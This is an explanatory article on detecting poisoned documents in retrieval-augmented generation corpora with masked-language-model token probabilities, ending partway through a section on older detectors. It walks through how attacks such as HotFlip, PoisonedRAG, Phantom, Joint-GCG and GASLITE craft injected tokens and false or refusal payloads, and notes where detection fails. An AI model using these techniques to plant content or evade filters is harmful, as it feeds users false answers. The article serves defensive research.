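# Detecting adversarial documents in a retrieval corpus with masked language model probabilities

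## What is a poisoned document, and what does a masked language model measure?

Corpus poisoning is an attack on systems that search a collection of texts. The attacker adds poisoned documents, which are written to rank highly for certain queries, so that the system returns them and the user gets a false or useless result. One way to find these documents is to use a masked language model (MLM), which predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. Words that an attacker picks only for their effect on the ranking tend to fit badly with the words around them, and an MLM gives them very low probability. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter based on this observation, called Gradient-based Masked Token Probability (GMTP), which is the main published method of its type.

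*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) described the attack for neural search systems and distinguished it from data poisoning, where the attacker tampers with a model's training examples. Corpus poisoning changes only the collection and leaves the model as it was. This has since become the usual approach. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 64 papers whose main contribution is an attack, and in 42 of them the attacker plants content in the knowledge source before any search takes place.

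### One query through a RAG system

Most of this work concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched by a retriever. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name. Part of RAG's appeal was that an operator could update the system's answers by changing the documents, without retraining the language model. An attacker who can change the documents can alter the answers in the same way.

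Take the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", an example from Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. Somewhere in the corpus a passage mentions the actor who played the villain Sauron. A keyword search may well miss it, because the words "bad guy" do not occur there. A dense retriever instead turns the question and the passage into vectors (lists of numbers) and compares those. In the system that Karpukhin and colleagues built, called DPR, one neural network encodes questions and another encodes passages, and each produces a vector of 768 numbers. The similarity of query q and document d is the dot product of their vectors:

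sim(q, d) = E_Q(q) · E_D(d)

Here E_Q is the query encoder and E_D is the document encoder. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. Training raises this sum for questions paired with passages that answer them and lowers it for other pairs, which is how "bad guy" and "villain" can end up close together.

Because a passage's vector does not depend on the question, the operator can compute all the passage vectors in advance and store them in an index. The Wikipedia corpus that Karpukhin and colleagues used has about 21 million passages. When the question arrives, the system encodes it, retrieves the k passages whose vectors have the highest dot products with the question's vector, and gives them to the language model along with the question. Kim and colleagues set k to 10. From the ten passages, the language model generates the answer "Sauron".

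No step in this basic design checks who wrote a passage. A passage gets into the top ten because of its vector, and anyone with a copy of the document encoder can compute that vector.

### What the attacker can do, and what the document must do

Attackers can often get text into a corpus easily. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes how they could edit Wikipedia, post fake news or host malicious websites, and how an insider could add text to a company's private documents. The paper cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents, far more than the attack needs.

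In the threat model for Kim and colleagues' detector, the attacker can add documents to the corpus and run both the retriever and the language model, but cannot retrain either. Running the retriever matters because it lets the attacker score a draft against the target query, change a word and score it again. The attacker needs the retriever the target system uses, since passages tuned against one retriever rarely work on another. When Zhong and colleagues tested such passages on a closely related retriever, the success rate stayed under 0.5%, and the passages did not work at all across different model families. Assuming the attacker has this access is still fair, because many RAG systems use retrievers that anybody can download.

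Other papers assume different attacker capabilities. Zou and colleagues' attacker cannot read the corpus or query the language model, and in the harder of their two settings cannot query the retriever either. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes the common assumption as an attacker who can write to part of the knowledge source, has no control over users' queries and has at most limited access to the models. Kim and colleagues' more capable attacker seems the better choice for testing a defence, because a filter that stops only weak attackers is of little use. Even so, their description does not include any knowledge of the filter itself among the attacker's capabilities.

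A poisoned document has two jobs, which Zou and colleagues state as two necessary conditions:

- **Retrieval condition.** The document must be among the top k for the target query, since otherwise the language model never receives it.
- **Generation condition.** With the document as its context, the language model must give the answer that the attacker wants.

Their running example has the target question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the target answer "Tim Cook". The two conditions can conflict. A document that only repeats the question would have a vector very close to the question's, but it gives the language model no answer to use. If a document instead states the false answer, genuine articles about OpenAI may push it out of the top ten. Zou and colleagues met both conditions by joining two pieces of text, one for each. When the attacker had no access to the retriever and added five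 such documents per question to a corpus of 2,681,468 legitimate texts, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions, a share called the attack success rate.

The payload, the part of a poisoned document that changes the answer, can be a false claim or a command, such as an instruction to refuse every question. It usually reads as normal English. In one poisoned document that Kim and colleagues print, the payload is a claim about uniform policies in American private schools. It follows a run of words that begins "dade approved sweaters none cheerleading", added to raise the document's similarity to the target query. These added words are called injected tokens, or "cheating tokens" in Kim and colleagues' phrase. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit that a language model reads and predicts. A detector that looks for ill-fitting words has a chance of catching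 the injected tokens, but it will find little evidence in the payload.

### Predicting a hidden word

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, the best-known masked language model, on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. Training selects 15% of the tokens at random, and the model has to restore them from the surrounding text, as in a cloze test. A mask symbol replaces 80% of the selected tokens, a random token replaces 10%, and the remaining 10% stay unchanged. Not all of them are masked because the mask symbol does not occur in the ordinary text that people later feed to the model. For each selected position, the model outputs a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 30,000, and training raises the probability of the original token.

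Once the model has this training, anyone can use it to examine a text that it has never met. Hide the token at position t, run the model, and read off the probability that it gives to the token which the text actually had in that place. This is the masked-token probability:

P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}, w_{t+1}, …, w_n)

or, in words, the probability of token w_t given all the other tokens. A model of the GPT kind predicts each token from the earlier ones alone, so its probability for the same token is P(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}).

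The difference can be large. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019) compares the two on the phrase "San Francisco". GPT-2, which reads left to right, gave "San" a probability of about 0.04%, because nothing comes before it and many other words could start a phrase. RoBERTa, an MLM, could use "Francisco" as context and gave "San" about 99%. Both models gave "Francisco" a little under 40% when it followed "San". An MLM is thus less likely to give a legitimate word a low probability just because the words that make it predictable come later.

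This example uses an invented sentence and invented probabilities, and counts each word as one token. If we mask "harbour" in "The ferry leaves the harbour at seven every morning," the model spreads its probability over the words that could fill the gap, perhaps 0.40 on "harbour", 0.25 on "port", 0.10 on "island" and small amounts on thousands of others. The masked-token probability of "harbour" is then 0.40.

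Now suppose that the document had "sweaters" in that slot. Hiding it leaves the same sentence with the same gap, so the model's predictions do not change. We read off the entry for "sweaters" instead, which might be 0.0000002, two million times lower than the entry for "harbour". An author could reasonably have written "pontoon", since ferries leave from pontoons, but its entry might be 0.001, still 400 times lower than that for "harbour". A low probability is therefore not proof of tampering, and much depends on how low it is.

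There is some evidence that these probabilities fall when text contains errors. Salazar and colleagues ran MLMs on tens of thousands of sentence pairs in which one sentence is acceptable English and the other contains a grammatical fault, usually in a single word. They summarised the masked-token probabilities as an average surprise per token, where higher means less predictable. For the smaller version of BERT, the average was about 59 on the acceptable sentences and 111 on the faulty ones. A stray "sweaters" is a much cruder error than a wrong verb ending, so it would probably produce a bigger gap. But the probabilities can also fall when the wording is correct. In the same paper, a BERT model trained on normally capitalised text gave a low probability to the first word of each utterance in lower-case speech transcripts, because the word was not capitalised.

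The MLM measures how well a token fits its surroundings, based on the kind of text the model was trained on. Whether a statement is true affects this measure only indirectly. A model could assign a fairly high probability to each word in the false sentence "Tim Cook is the CEO of OpenAI" because the sentence is well formed and of a familiar type.

### Scoring a filter on ten documents

A filter of this kind looks at the retrieved documents and removes the ones it judges to be poisoned. Suppose that a query has exactly two relevant documents in the whole corpus, and that the retriever returns these ten:

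| Rank | Document | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | poisoned | remove |
| 2 | poisoned | remove |
| 3 | legitimate, relevant | keep |
| 4 | poisoned | remove |
| 5 | legitimate, relevant | keep |
| 6 | legitimate, not relevant | remove |
| 7 | poisoned | keep |
| 8 | legitimate, not relevant | keep |
| 9 | legitimate, not relevant | remove |
| 10 | legitimate, not relevant | keep |

The filtering rate is the share of the retrieved poisoned documents that the filter removes, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that it wrongly removes, 2 of 6, or 0.33. Precision is the share of the removed documents that were poisoned, 3 of 5, or 0.60. Precision depends on how many of the documents are poisoned. If all ten were legitimate, removing even one would give a precision of zero. Kim and colleagues also report a "precision", but theirs is the share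 of the tokens picked out by GMTP that the attacker had injected.

They calculate the filtering rate by counting the poisoned documents in the top ten before and after filtering. Before the second count, they fill the empty places with the next most similar documents, which can also be poisoned. This is presumably why one weak filter in their comparison had a rate slightly below zero.

None of these three numbers takes account of order, but users and language models both get more from a good document near the top. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) therefore chose nDCG@10, or normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results, as the measure for *BEIR*, a collection of search tests that Kim and colleagues draw on. *LaPraDoR* (2022), a paper on another dense retriever, gives the formula in its appendix for documents that are either relevant or not. Each relevant document at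 rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to a total, which is then divided by the highest total that any ordering could reach.

In the example, the relevant documents are at ranks 3 and 5 before filtering and contribute 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89. At ranks 1 and 2 they would contribute 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so nDCG@10 before filtering is 0.89/1.63, or 0.54. The filter removes everything ranked above them, which moves them up to ranks 1 and 2 and raises the score to 1.00, even though one poisoned document remains at rank 3.

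If the filter had instead removed the document at rank 5 and kept the one at rank 6, the filtering rate, false-positive rate and precision would be the same, but nDCG@10 would be only 0.61, because one of the two useful documents would be gone. In the three BEIR datasets that Kim and colleagues use, Thakur and colleagues count on average between 1.1 and 2.0 relevant documents per query. Most of the legitimate documents in a top ten are therefore not relevant to the query, and in practice a filter with a low false-positive rate can easily remove one that is.

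### The idea under test

Salazar and colleagues remarked in passing that a spike in surprise at one position might reveal a disfluency. Kim and colleagues propose a filter that applies this idea to retrieved documents. They expect injected tokens to be hard to predict from their context, because the attacker chose them for their similarity to a query, and most words in a legitimate document to be easier to predict. If injected tokens turn out to be easy to predict, poisoned documents get through and the filtering rate drops. If legitimate documents contain too many hard-to-predict words like "pontoon", the filter removes those documents, which raises the false-positive rate and lowers nDCG@10.

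## Why does text written to fool a retriever contain improbable tokens?

Most attacks of this kind find their injected tokens with HotFlip, a method that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2018 for fooling text classifiers. HotFlip replaces one token at a time and picks each replacement for its effect on a score. In corpus poisoning, the score is the similarity between the document and the target query. This score doesn't account for whether the text is grammatical or makes sense, so HotFlip can choose a token that doesn't fit the words around it.

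### How HotFlip picks a token

Trying every possible text is infeasible. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, calculate that 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,500 can form about 10^135 sequences. Even testing every vocabulary entry at a single position would require running the document encoder about 30,000 times. HotFlip replaces most of these runs with an estimate.

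Inside the encoder, each vocabulary entry has an embedding, the vector of numbers from which the encoder's computation starts. Let e_old be the embedding of the token now in the slot, and e_v the embedding of a candidate v. The gradient, written ∇sim, is a vector of the same length. Each of its entries gives the rate at which the similarity would change if the matching entry of e_old rose slightly. The similarity after the swap is then roughly

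sim(after) ≈ sim(before) + (e_v − e_old) · ∇sim

This is a first-order estimate, which assumes that the similarity keeps changing at its current rate. Since e_old is the same for every candidate, ranking the candidates by e_v · ∇sim gives the same order as ranking them by the full estimate, and one matrix multiplication computes this score for the whole vocabulary.

Suppose an attacker wants the sentence "The ferry leaves the harbour at seven every morning" to rank highly for a query about school uniforms. Suppose also that each embedding has only two numbers and that the gradient at "harbour" is (2, −1).

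| Candidate | Embedding | e_v · ∇sim | Masked-token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| harbour (current) | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| port | (0.3, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| island | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| uniform | (0.8, −0.3) | 1.9 | 0.0000005 |
| sweaters | (0.9, −0.4) | 2.2 | 0.0000002 |

HotFlip ranks the candidates by the third column and ignores the fourth, so "sweaters" comes first. "Port" would leave a sensible sentence but gain the attacker almost nothing.

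The estimate is rough because swapping one word for another is not a small change. When Su and colleagues compared the estimate with the true effect of each swap, the gradient picked the best token 9% of the time and one of the top ten 58% of the time. Zhong and colleagues therefore use it only to shortlist tokens. At each step they choose a position at random, take the 100 candidates with the highest estimates, run the encoder on each version of the passage and keep the one with the highest actual similarity. They start with a random passage from the corpus and repeat this step 5,000 times on a text of 50 tokens, or about 100 times per position, so little of the original passage is likely to survive.

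A token chosen without regard to its context will rarely suit it by luck. The MLM's probabilities for one position add up to 1, so at most 100 tokens can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and at most 1,000 can have 0.001 or more. In a vocabulary of 30,000, a token chosen this way has at most a 1 in 300 chance of reaching 0.01 and a 1 in 30 chance of reaching 0.001. In a run of 30 such tokens, we should expect no more than one to reach 0.001. The MLM also has very little to base a prediction on within a long run of injected tokens, because the words on both sides are injected too.

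The odd words come from selecting only for similarity, and they would appear even without the gradient. Su and colleagues also ran a baseline that draws its candidates at random and keeps whichever raises the similarity most. Against Contriever, a dense retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages, one passage made this way reached the top 20 for 80% of test questions, compared with 91% for HotFlip, which uses the gradient to search more efficiently. Su and colleagues searched samples of 10,000 passages, so these rates are higher than a full corpus would give.

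The resulting text is strange, as expected. Zhong and colleagues scored ten of their adversarial passages with GPT-2, and the average probability per token separated them almost perfectly from Wikipedia passages. That test did not use masked-token probabilities, but Kim and colleagues later measured those and found them very low. Su and colleagues concede that their outputs often lack coherence and would be easy to filter.

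### The injected part and the payload

The attack by Zhong and colleagues originally had no payload. They wanted to push useless passages into the results for as many questions as possible, including ones the attacker had never seen, so they scored a passage by its average similarity to a whole set of training queries. To make several passages, they clustered similar queries and tuned one passage to each cluster.

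They then added a message by fixing a conspiracy slogan about chemtrails at the start of each passage and letting HotFlip change only the tokens after it. With one such passage in the corpus, the retriever returned it in the top 20 for 11.7% of test questions, and with ten passages the figure was 59.6%. Without the slogan, the figures were 84.2% and 98.1%. The slogan is unrelated to most questions, so the tokens after it had to compensate.

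In PoisonedRAG, an attack by Zou and colleagues, the attacker writes a separate document for each target question, so the false information can be on the right subject from the start. Each document consists of S, the text that gets it retrieved, and I, the false information. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and tunes S to maximise the similarity between the whole document and the question, leaving I unchanged. When Kim and colleagues recreated this attack to test their filter, they started with S as 30 mask tokens and ran HotFlip on it for 30 rounds, with 100 candidates per round.

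The printed example begins with "dade approved sweaters" and continues with "champaign stadiumlium skinned" before the claim about school uniforms. Sweaters and cheerleading have some connection with school clothing, but the words appear where they don't fit into any sentence. "Stadiumlium" shows another source of improbable tokens. Some tokens are only pieces of words, and HotFlip may attach one to a word that it never completes in ordinary English.

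Phantom, an attack by Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), targets every query that contains a certain trigger word. Kim and colleagues' version uses "iPhone" as the trigger and only five documents for all the queries that contain it. Each document has three parts: 128 tokens that HotFlip tunes to match queries with the trigger, 16 tokens that a related method tunes to make the language model more likely to obey, and finally a plain command to refuse the question. The printed example opens with "padded internationallydatric carrbha deteruil".

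Phantom tunes its two sets of tokens separately. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-GCG*, argue that this is wasteful, because a change that helps retrieval may weaken the document's effect on the answer, and the other way round. Their attack tunes one string for both purposes. At each step it computes a gradient from the retriever and another from the language model, converts them to a common vocabulary, and adds them together:

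G_joint = (1 − α) · G_gen + α · G_ret

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much retrieval counts, and the method adjusts it as the attack proceeds. The reported attack success rates are 5% higher on average than those of earlier methods, and up to 25% higher. Neither gradient measures how natural the string is, which matters for detection. Each token now has to serve two purposes instead of one, which if anything leaves fewer natural-sounding words to choose from.

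### How well these attacks work

Papers on retrieval attacks often report the top-k hit rate, which is the share of test queries for which at least one poisoned document reaches the top k. Several call this the attack success rate too, but it doesn't measure what the language model answers.

Zhong and colleagues' best-known results come from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search questions with a corpus of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. Against Contriever, a single poisoned passage had a top-20 hit rate of 84.2%, and 50 passages had 99.4%. DPR was much harder to fool. Against the version trained on NQ, one passage never worked, and 50 had a hit rate of 18.8%. With 500 passages, still under 0.02% of the corpus, the rate was at least 50% for every retriever in the main experiments. Passages tuned to NQ questions also worked in other collections. On questions about finance, 50 of them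 had a hit rate of 94.1%.

Contriever is vulnerable partly because it scores documents by dot product, which depends on the length of the document's vector as well as its direction. A document with a very long vector can therefore score highly for many different queries. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) found that poisoned passages tuned against Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages in the same collection. Against Dragon+, a newer retriever, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, a much smaller relative difference, and the attack was less successful.

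In the same paper, Li and colleagues reproduced most of Zhong and colleagues' results. One exception was a version of Contriever with extra training on search data, for which the hit rate on NQ with one passage was 0.5% in the original paper and 48.4% in the rerun. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original. They also cut the time needed to generate each 50-token passage from about four hours on one graphics processor to 15 minutes, by computing the gradient once for the average of a batch of query vectors instead of once for each query.

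They also dropped the assumption that the attacker has a set of real user queries, and tuned the passages to resemble other passages in the corpus. Poisoned passages equal to 0.01% of the corpus achieved a hit rate above 80% against both versions of Contriever on two small collections. The same attack had little effect on DPR or Dragon+.

HotFlip may understate what an attacker can do. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) presents a stronger method, GASLITE, which changes several tokens per step and averages the gradient over several variants of the text. Unlike Zhong and colleagues' method, it also checks that the tokens stay the same when they are converted to text and tokenized again. This matters because an attacker can only add text to a corpus, and the retriever may split that text into different tokens from the ones the attacker tuned. In each of the paper's tests,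 the document began with a fixed harmful message, followed by 100 injected tokens.

When the attacker knew the exact query, GASLITE ranked its document first every time, across 50 queries and nine retrievers. When the attacker knew only the subject of the queries, such as Harry Potter, ten documents in a corpus of 8.8 million reached the top ten for more than half of the unseen queries on that subject. That result is an average over eight subjects and held for six of the nine retrievers. When the queries had no particular subject, 100 documents reached the top ten for between 5% and 20% of queries on most retrievers.

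Many newer retrievers are built from text-generating large language models, and HotFlip works less well on most of them. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on six of these retrievers and on two older designs, Contriever and BGE-M3. In the table, MS MARCO is a collection of web passages and search queries, and HotpotQA is a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

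| Retriever | NQ | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| DIVER | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| ReasonIR | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are top-20 hit rates with 50 poisoned documents. Larger retrievers seem to resist the attack better. On HotpotQA, the rate fell from 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 retriever to 11.0% for the largest. It is unclear why GTE does so well, since its developers have not published its training details.

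The low figures don't show that retrievers are safe, because they describe HotFlip documents that have to work for a broad range of unseen questions. When Ben-Tov and Sharif aimed GASLITE at single known queries, it reached the top ten every time against the smallest Qwen3 retriever and two other recent models. PoisonedRAG also targets single known queries, which is easier. In Kim and colleagues' tests, all 1,000 of its documents reached the top ten for their queries with Contriever, and 773 did so with DPR on NQ.

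The strings used to attack newer retrievers look even odder than the older ones. Li and colleagues' 2026 examples, from the attack on DIVER, mix English fragments with Chinese, Turkish and German ones. In an English document, the non-English fragments should be at least as hard to predict as a stray "sweaters".

Later tests support Zhong and colleagues' finding that such documents rarely work against another retriever. In the 2025 reproduction, most hit rates across seven retrievers were 0.0% when the passages came from a different model. In the 2026 study, every pairing of different retrievers stayed below 1%. An attacker could still try training a copy of the target retriever and tuning against that. The poor transfer suggests that injected tokens work largely by exploiting quirks of one encoder. If they worked mainly through their meaning, they should also affect other retrievers, which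 all learn to match texts by meaning. A token chosen to exploit an encoder's quirks has no reason to fit the sentence around it. Wang and colleagues do report that their documents transfer well between retrievers. One possible reason is that each document usually targets a single query, so its subject matter can help it match that query.

### Where the argument stops

Text written to fool a retriever tends to contain improbable tokens, but there are exceptions. The clearest is a document that borrows the words of the query. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a simple baseline that adds the query to a harmful message. The message alone never reached the top ten, but with the query added it did so for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. A copied question is an ordinary sentence, so an MLM can predict many of its words from the rest. The black-box version of PoisonedRAG also copies the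 query.

Copying works best when the attacker knows the query's wording. For unseen queries on a subject, the same baseline failed against every retriever except the two versions of Contriever. An attacker who wants to cover many phrasings has more need of tuning, which brings back the odd words. One GASLITE string for Harry Potter queries reads "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies". A passage that Zhong and colleagues tuned to basketball questions contains "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull", where Russell is a famous player's name. Such words match the subject, so an MLM may well assign "Radcliffe" a higher probability near "wizard" than in a sentence about ferries, but nobody would write the words in that order.

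A payload that already resembles the query needs fewer injected tokens to be retrieved. Kim and colleagues repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on DPR and NQ with a single injected token per document. The number of documents retrieved fell from 773 to 282, which is still more than a quarter of the attack's documents. These documents are almost entirely normal prose, with only one odd token for a detector to find. Phantom depends much more on its injected tokens. When Kim and colleagues cut them to ten, Phantom's five documents appeared only five times in the results for 200 queries, compared with 145 times at full length.

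Nonsense can also have high masked-token probabilities. When Zhong and colleagues tried their attack on BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, the tuning produced passages such as the word "what" repeated 50 times. An MLM would probably assign a high probability to a hidden "what" among 49 others. This is a minor worry in practice, because the passages never reached the top 20 even with BM25.

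The argument therefore applies to attacks that choose tokens for similarity alone, or for similarity and their effect on the language model. These include Zhong and colleagues' attack, white-box PoisonedRAG, Phantom, Joint-GCG and GASLITE in its standard form. It does not apply to copied queries or to a false article that somebody has written in normal English. It is weaker for attacks whose score also penalizes unnatural text. This idea predates most work on RAG. *FlippedRAG* (2025) describes an earlier attack on search systems, called Collision, that used a language model in this way.

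Even for the attacks that the argument covers, detection is difficult because legitimate words can be improbable too, like "pontoon" in the ferry sentence. Kim and colleagues note that even a relevant document may have a few rare but important tokens that are hard for an MLM to predict. If each token in a legitimate document had an independent 2% chance of falling below some probability cut-off, a 100-token document would have an 87% chance of containing at least one such token. A filter that removed every document with a single improbable token would then remove most of the corpus.

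## How are masked-token probabilities turned into a score for a document?

A masked language model gives a probability for every token, and a filter has to combine these into a single decision about the document. Removing every document with one improbable token would discard too much legitimate text, but averaging over the whole text can hide a small group of injected tokens.

### Adding up the whole text

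Salazar and colleagues use a score called the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL). To compute it, mask the first token, record the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the original, and put the token back. Then do the same for every other token and add up the results:

PLL(W) = Σ log P(w_t | all the other tokens in W)

With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 adds −0.69 to the sum and a token with probability 0.0001 adds −9.21. Since almost every token adds something negative, a long text will usually have a lower PLL than a short one that is equally natural. Dividing by the number of tokens, N, corrects for this, and taking the exponential gives the pseudo-perplexity:

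PPPL(W) = exp(−PLL(W) / N)

If every token has probability 0.5, the pseudo-perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens at each position. Salazar and colleagues found average pseudo-perplexities of 59 for acceptable sentences and 111 for faulty ones. Pseudo-perplexities are comparable only between models that split text into the same tokens, so an operator who chose a cut-off with BERT could not reuse it with RoBERTa.

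Ordinary perplexity has the same formula as pseudo-perplexity, except that each probability depends only on the preceding tokens. Multiplying those left-to-right probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, but multiplying masked-token probabilities does not, because each token helps to predict the others. For "San Francisco", GPT-2's perplexity is about 77 and RoBERTa's pseudo-perplexity is about 1.7. The product of RoBERTa's two probabilities is about 0.37. This measures how well the two words fit each other, which Salazar and colleagues call self-consistency, rather than the chance that a two-word text reads "San Francisco".

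For a filter, the difference matters most near the start of a document. GPT-2 predicts the first few words of any text poorly and improves as the context grows. In the PoisonedRAG document about school uniforms, the injected tokens are at the start. BERT's average surprise was roughly flat across the speech transcripts that Salazar and colleagues tested, so a spike in the middle of a text is probably related to the token there. The exceptions were the uncapitalised first word and the last word. Final words are generally hard to predict, and these were harder because the transcripts ended at pauses in speech rather than at the ends of sentences. Splitting long documents into passages mid-sentence might cause similar spikes in legitimate text.

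Salazar and colleagues also trained BERT to estimate the PLL in one pass, without masking anything. This is faster, but it outputs only the total, and a filter that examines the least predictable tokens needs each token's value.

### Mean, minimum or the lowest few

Take an invented document of 100 tokens, in which 90 natural tokens have a probability of 0.5 and 10 injected tokens have a probability of 0.0001. Its PLL is

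90 × ln 0.5 + 10 × ln 0.0001 = −62.4 − 92.1 = −154.5

and its pseudo-perplexity is exp(1.545), or about 4.7. The same text without the injected tokens would have a pseudo-perplexity of 2. That is a clear difference in a made-up example where all natural tokens are equally predictable, but real texts vary much more. A legitimate document whose tokens all had a probability of 0.21 would also have a pseudo-perplexity of 4.7. The plain mean of the probabilities is even less useful, since it only falls from 0.50 to 0.45. The mean of the five lowest probabilities falls from 0.5 to 0.0001, a factor of 5,000.

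The table adds a long poisoned document and a legitimate document with one very rare word. All natural tokens have a probability of 0.5 except the rare word, which has 0.0001.

| Document | Mean | Pseudo-perplexity | Minimum | Mean of lowest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, 100 tokens | 0.500 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate, 100 tokens, one rare word | 0.495 | 2.2 | 0.0001 | 0.4 |
| Poisoned, 100 tokens, 10 injected | 0.450 | 4.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
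| Poisoned, 1,000 tokens, 10 injected | 0.495 | 2.2 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The legitimate document with a rare word and the long poisoned document have the same mean and pseudo-perplexity because 1% of the tokens in each are improbable. With these probabilities, the pseudo-perplexity is 2 × 5,000^f, where f is the fraction of improbable tokens. The same number of injected tokens therefore raises the score less in a longer document, where natural tokens make up more of the average. Ten injected tokens give a pseudo-perplexity of 4.7 in a 100-token document (10% of the tokens), 2.4 in a 500-token document (2%) and 2.2 in a 1,000-token document (1%).

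The minimum does not have this problem, but one rare word can lower it as much as ten injected tokens. If each token independently has a 2% chance of falling below the cut-off, as assumed earlier, most legitimate 100-token documents contain at least one such token, but only about 5% contain five or more. Using the five lowest probabilities therefore avoids wrongly flagging most short documents with an odd word or two.

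Using the five lowest token probabilities works less well for long documents. If each token in a legitimate document independently has the same 2% chance of falling below the cut-off, about 90% of legitimate documents with 400 tokens would contain at least five such tokens. As documents get longer, an average score therefore misses more poisoned documents, while a score based on the lowest five tokens wrongly flags more legitimate ones. The independence assumption is also optimistic, since a specialised article may contain many unusual terms.

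GMTP handles document length by considering only the tokens that most affect the document's similarity to the query, up to a maximum of ten. Kim and colleagues define the document's P-score as the mean of the M lowest masked-token probabilities among those tokens, with M set to 5. When they varied M, low values often hurt retrieval because a few rare but important words could cause a relevant document to be filtered out. High values reduced the filtering rate because the mean then included natural tokens from the poisoned documents.

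High values have this effect because the P-score is an arithmetic mean, so one predictable token can outweigh several improbable ones. Four tokens at 0.0001 and one at 0.5 have a mean of 0.1, a thousand times higher than five tokens at 0.0001. Averaging the logarithms, as pseudo-perplexity does, would give the equivalent of 0.0005, but it would also lower the score of the table's legitimate document with one rare word from 0.4 to 0.09. The arithmetic mean is the more cautious choice, and it works best when an attack leaves at least M injected tokens for the filter to detect.

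In Kim and colleagues' own data, with DPR as the retriever, poisoned documents had an average P-score of at most 0.0006 for every attack and dataset, while legitimate documents averaged between 0.14 and 0.34.

### When a word is several tokens

All these scores use the probability of a hidden token to measure how well it fits the text, but this can be misleading when the token is only part of a word. *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) gives the example "The traveler lost the souvenir", in which BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". If we hide only "so", the model can easily predict it from "uven" and "ir", because hardly any other English word ends that way. The whole word is harder to predict, since a traveler could have lost many things.

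Kauf and Ivanova's correction hides the target piece and all later pieces of the same word. The score for the word is then

P(so | context) × P(uven | so, context) × P(ir | so, uven, context)

where the context is the rest of the sentence. This is how one would calculate the probability of the three pieces from left to right, except that the model can also use the words after "souvenir". They also tested a version that hides the entire word each time. It tends to penalise rare words too heavily, because the model then has to guess "uven" without knowing that the word begins with "so".

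These invented probabilities show the effect:

| What the model must predict without | "so" | "uven" | "ir" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target piece only | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| The target and later pieces | 0.002 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.001 |
| The whole word | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.000000006 |

Kauf and Ivanova checked the scores against some basic expectations, for instance that longer sentences should on average be less probable. On a set of short, simple sentences, the original PLL rated longer sentences as more probable on average, while both alternatives rated them as less probable. Their left-to-right correction also agreed best with word frequency, giving common words higher scores than rare ones. BERT's tokenizer split 19.6% of the words in that set, but only 8% in two larger collections, where the effects were weaker. On the pairs of acceptable and faulty sentences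 that Salazar and colleagues used, the smaller BERT scored the acceptable sentence higher 84.2% of the time with the original score, 84.7% with the correction and 83.1% with whole words hidden.

The inflated probabilities partly help a filter. Many names and technical terms in legitimate documents are rare words that the tokenizer splits, and hiding one piece at a time makes them look predictable. Correcting the error would lower the scores of those documents, so the operator would need to reset the threshold. Hiding whole words could be even worse, because one three-piece surname might then supply three of the five lowest probabilities, and averaging five tokens would give little protection.

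The inflation should be smaller for HotFlip's injected tokens, because HotFlip chooses each piece separately. In "stadiumlium", for example, "stadium" does little to make "lium" predictable. But a complete rare word in the injected text would still get an inflated score, just as a legitimate name does. The correction would therefore probably catch more injected words but also flag more legitimate ones. Kauf and Ivanova were comparing language models and did not test detection, so it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

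### Detectors built for classifiers

Researchers used language models to detect manipulated text before GMTP, mostly to defend text classifiers, such as programs that sort news stories by topic or judge whether a film review is positive.

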